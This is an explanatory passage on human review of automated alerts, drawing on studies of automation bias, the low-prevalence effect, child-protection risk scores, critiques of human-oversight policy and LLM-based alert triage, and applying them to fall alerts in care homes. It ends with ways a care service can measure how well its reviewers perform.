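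In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who were initially wrong switched to the AI's correct answer 64% of the time, and those who were initially right resisted its wrong answer 65% of the time.

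Physicians kept their correct answer in 92% of cases when no source seemed to support the AI's error, but in only 35% when at least one did. These figures come from just 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign convincing sources at random, so the questions that had them may simply have been harder.

Asking staff whether they trust a system is a poor way to detect automation bias. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mainly of nurses, participants said they trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones, yet accepted half of the incorrect ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice, whether it was correct or incorrect.

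In most of these experiments, the AI was right at least half the time, but fall alerts are usually false, and staff soon learn this. A carer who reviews them may therefore be less prone to automation bias than these doctors were, and more likely to dismiss a true alert.

### Missing true events when they are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that made the effect widely known. People in it missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The effect also occurs among professionals, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners.

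Reviewing alerts should be easier than watching everything, because the alert has already screened out most uneventful periods. In the invented 50-room home with one event a day, a real event happens in about 0.08% of room-hours, but 13% of alerts are true. If the home had one event a month, only 0.5% of alerts would be true, and the reviewer would see about 200 false alerts for each real event. That rate is in the range where the low-prevalence effect is strong. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the share of real targets in cancer screening and baggage checks at well below 1%.

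Rarity may increase misses less when the target is easy to see. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer abnormalities, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy. A resident lying in the middle of a lit room is easier to spot than a small tumour, but a blurred figure half hidden by a bed may not be.

Watching a live feed brings a further problem, because an operator who looks away from a bank of screens can miss a fall. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes vigilance, which means waiting for a brief signal during a long watch, from searching an image that stays on view. A reviewer can replay a saved clip, so saved clips are safer for night shifts.

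### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them software that scores each report from 1 to 20, using records such as past contact with welfare services. The software also flags the reports with the highest predicted risk that a child will be removed from home. Workers need a supervisor's approval to leave a flagged report uninvestigated.

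The county later found that a fault had fed wrong data into some scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study how workers treated wrong scores in real cases. Workers sent 66% of all flagged reports for investigation, but only 57% of those the software had flagged by mistake.

The reviewers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose scores were too low for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others.

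Workers still followed most of the mistaken flags. Some of those decisions were probably right, though, because many wrong scores were close to the correct ones and a report may deserve investigation for reasons the score leaves out.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest why the workers caught so many errors. The workers had heard the call, and they had the access and time to check the original records, which were correct even when the software had misread them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed. Staff who have only ever worked with a score may be worse at noticing when it is wrong.

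Two later studies examined the same county. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the software alone would have made more racially unequal decisions than the workers did. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, which studied a child abuse hotline, found that senior workers were far more likely than junior ones to call for an investigation at the same score.

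Two randomised trials have since tested whether such scores improve decisions when people stay in charge. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly varied whether teams of social workers could see a score for a reported family. Children in the group with visible scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams ordered about as many investigations as before. The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that having the score freed them to think about what had recently changed in the family.

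Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with scores did better than the algorithm would have done alone. The trial had no group that followed the algorithm alone, so they could not compare the two directly.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes the second trial, which covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

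The benefits may not last everywhere. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared morning meetings, where teams could see a score, with afternoon meetings, where they could not. Seeing the score had modest effects on decisions about low-risk families, and these faded over time. Vaithianathan helped develop the tool that Grimon and Mills tested, so she had little reason to play down the benefits.

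Both trials show that people can use a score well, but this doesn't show that they can catch its errors. The reviewers also worked in much better conditions than a carer on a night shift. Grimon and Mills's teams of about five people met on weekday mornings with the family's records in front of them, while a carer who gets a fall alert at 3 a.m. may be alone with a phone.

### Green's criticism of human oversight

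*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws and policy documents. Twenty of them restrict decisions made solely by machines, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that people must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues that most research shows people cannot do what human oversight policies expect of them. They defer to wrong advice, and when they do override an algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases. Green also argues that promising human oversight creates a false sense of security. The promise makes a flawed system look acceptable and shifts blame away from the people who built or bought it. Allegheny County, for example, answered concerns about its software by stressing that supervisors had full discretion.

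A care provider could likewise buy an inaccurate sensor and reassure families that a person checks every alert.

The child-protection trials, published after Green's article, are the best answer to the first criticism because they show professionals making better decisions with an algorithm's help. They do not refute Green's general point, which the experiments with doctors since 2021 mostly support. The more reasonable conclusion is that oversight works only in some conditions.

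*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight. A reviewer needs the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to do the job and the right intentions. A carer exhausted by a double shift may lack the self-control, and one who forwards every alert to avoid blame does not have the right intentions.

Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, argues that oversight should be designed to allow for reviewers who may be incompetent or have harmful incentives. An article in The Parliament Magazine criticises the EU's AI Act for assuming that oversight will work, and calls for mandatory tests of whether it does. Such tests would be hard to standardise. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) points out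 that a checklist could include endless requirements, from the reviewer's skills to the maximum length of a shift.

These replies agree with much of Green's argument. His second criticism applies to any service that uses human review to justify an inaccurate system but has never measured how well its reviewers perform.

### What helps reviewers

Reviewers need evidence that does not come from the system's own conclusion. The Allegheny workers had the original records and Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses had the patient's chart, but the South Australian monitoring centre had only a text message. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that evidence the AI selects is riskier. For a fall alert, this favours showing the whole recording over a single frame captioned "fall detected".

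Warnings about specific cases may also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each suggestion, based on ratings from three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. They saw both cues together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. A monitoring system could mark an alert as doubtful when a second sensor's reading conflicts with it.

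The evidence on time is less direct. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on automated advice. Reviewers who have 30 seconds per alert should therefore show more automation bias than those who have several minutes.

Reviewers can act on their doubts only if they have the authority to stop a response. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to reject a flag, yet workers still left about a third of flagged reports uninvestigated. If approval had been harder to obtain, some of the mistaken flags might have led to investigations.

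The low-prevalence effect has proved difficult to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study that tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was mixing in short bursts of images with many targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but it also led to more false alarms. A care home could imitate this remedy with brief training sessions using recordings of real falls. The extra false alarms would be acceptable if the next step were a visit to the room, but not if it were a call to the police.

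Another approach is to plant test cases among the real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* proposes this, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection any more than having two people read each image.

### Language models as first reviewers

A language model could review alerts before a person sees them. One of the four tests described here ran in working emergency departments, with a system built to alert nurses. All four measured the model's accuracy, not whether patients did better.

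The most encouraging results come from two emergency departments in San Diego. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added a language model to an existing sepsis alert. When the alert's score was uncertain, the model searched the doctors' notes for signs of sepsis and of illnesses that resemble it. In the first six weeks of use, 58% of the combined system's alerts were true, compared with 25% for the original alert on the same patients. Both caught 71% of sepsis cases. Sepsis was common among the 754 visits, at 18%, so a smaller share of alerts would be true in most settings.

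Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, tested an AI agent called Sentinel on 500 readings of blood pressure, oxygen, pulse and weight that patients had taken at home. The agent looked up each patient's history and rated how urgently the reading needed a response. Measured against the majority view of the clinicians who judged each reading, it caught 88.5% of the readings that needed action within a day, with a specificity of 85.7%. About 64% of its urgent alerts were correct, compared with 41% of those triggered by fixed limits.

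Sentinel also caught more emergencies than any one of the six clinicians. But the clinicians worked from prepared summaries and typically spent 7 to 28 seconds on each reading, which may be less care than they would take with a real patient. All the researchers worked for AnsibleHealth, which developed Sentinel. The company says the agent is deployed in patient care, but this evaluation used only past readings.

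Junca and Junca (2026), in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, studied the problem closest to a care home's. Their company's prototype uses Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to check short clips from a thermal camera for falls. In 76 hours of ordinary life in one occupied room, the model reviewed 395 clips and raised no false alarms, while two conventional detectors in the same room raised 14 and 24 false alarms a day. However, the model recognised only four of nine staged falls visible to the camera.

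Many of those misses occurred because one sentence in the model's instructions stated that a person who drops out of view has not fallen. Without that sentence, the model caught all nine falls, but it also classed people who lay down on purpose as having fallen. A supplier could therefore change how many falls a system misses by editing a single sentence, so homes should ask for new test results after any such edit.

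Seventy-six hours is also too short to establish a low false-alarm rate. The result is consistent with up to 1.2 false alarms a day per room, which would be 60 a day in a 50-room home.

*Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) reports the weakest test, which used 98 invented cases to test software that filters out false alerts. The software correctly suppressed 84% of them. All 98 cases were false alerts, so a program that suppressed everything would have scored 100%. The test therefore cannot show how many true alerts the software would have blocked.

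Trials in live care are still rare. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found 13 reports on AI agents in nursing, but only two evaluated nurses working with such a system in practice. None of the 13 showed that the AI reduced nurses' overall workload.

Having an AI review alerts first would also change the human reviewer's job. If most of the alerts that reach her are true, she is less likely to dismiss a real event out of habit, but more likely to accept a false alert. She would never see the alerts the AI dismissed unless the service showed her some of them.

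### How a service can measure its own review

A service can start by measuring the share of alerts that its reviewers overturn. If 87% of alerts are false and reviewers overturn almost none, they are just passing alerts on. But a high share does not prove the review is good. The table compares three reviewers in the invented home, which gets 0.9 true and 6 false alerts a day.

| Reviewer | Alerts overturned | True alerts dismissed |
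|---|---|---|
| The careful reviewer from the earlier calculation | 79% | 5% |
| Accepts every alert | 0% | 0% |
| Dismisses 79% of alerts at random | 79% | 79% |

The first and third reviewers overturn the same share of alerts, so the service also needs to know how many true alerts each one dismisses. To find out, someone other than the original reviewer has to check the dismissed alerts against recordings, incident reports and hospital visits.

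In Kim and colleagues' study, two doctors looked again at 17 readings that Sentinel had rated at least two levels more urgent than most of the clinicians had. The clinicians had dismissed nine of them as "not an issue", but neither doctor gave any of the 17 that rating.

A home this size should check every dismissed alert, because a small sample can easily miss the true ones. The careful reviewer dismisses about 163 alerts a month, of which only one or two are true. A random sample of 50 would contain no true alerts about two thirds of the time. If it contained none, up to 6% of dismissed alerts could still be true, or about one missed event every three days. At 30 seconds each, checking all 163 would take less than an hour and a half.

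The service could also measure misses by planting alerts. It could occasionally show reviewers a recording of an earlier fall and count how often they dismiss it. It would need to tell staff about this practice in advance and intercept each planted alert before anyone calls an ambulance.

The service should also measure the delay that review adds by recording when each alert goes out, when the reviewer decides and when help arrives. It should report true alerts separately, because a delayed response to a false alert harms nobody. The slowest tenth of responses matter more than the average, which can look good even if a few residents wait for hours.

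These figures are most useful when the service breaks them down by reviewer and shift. In the Sentinel study, one clinician rated 0.8% of readings as emergencies and another rated 16%. If two night reviewers differed that much, whether a resident got an ambulance could depend on who was on duty.
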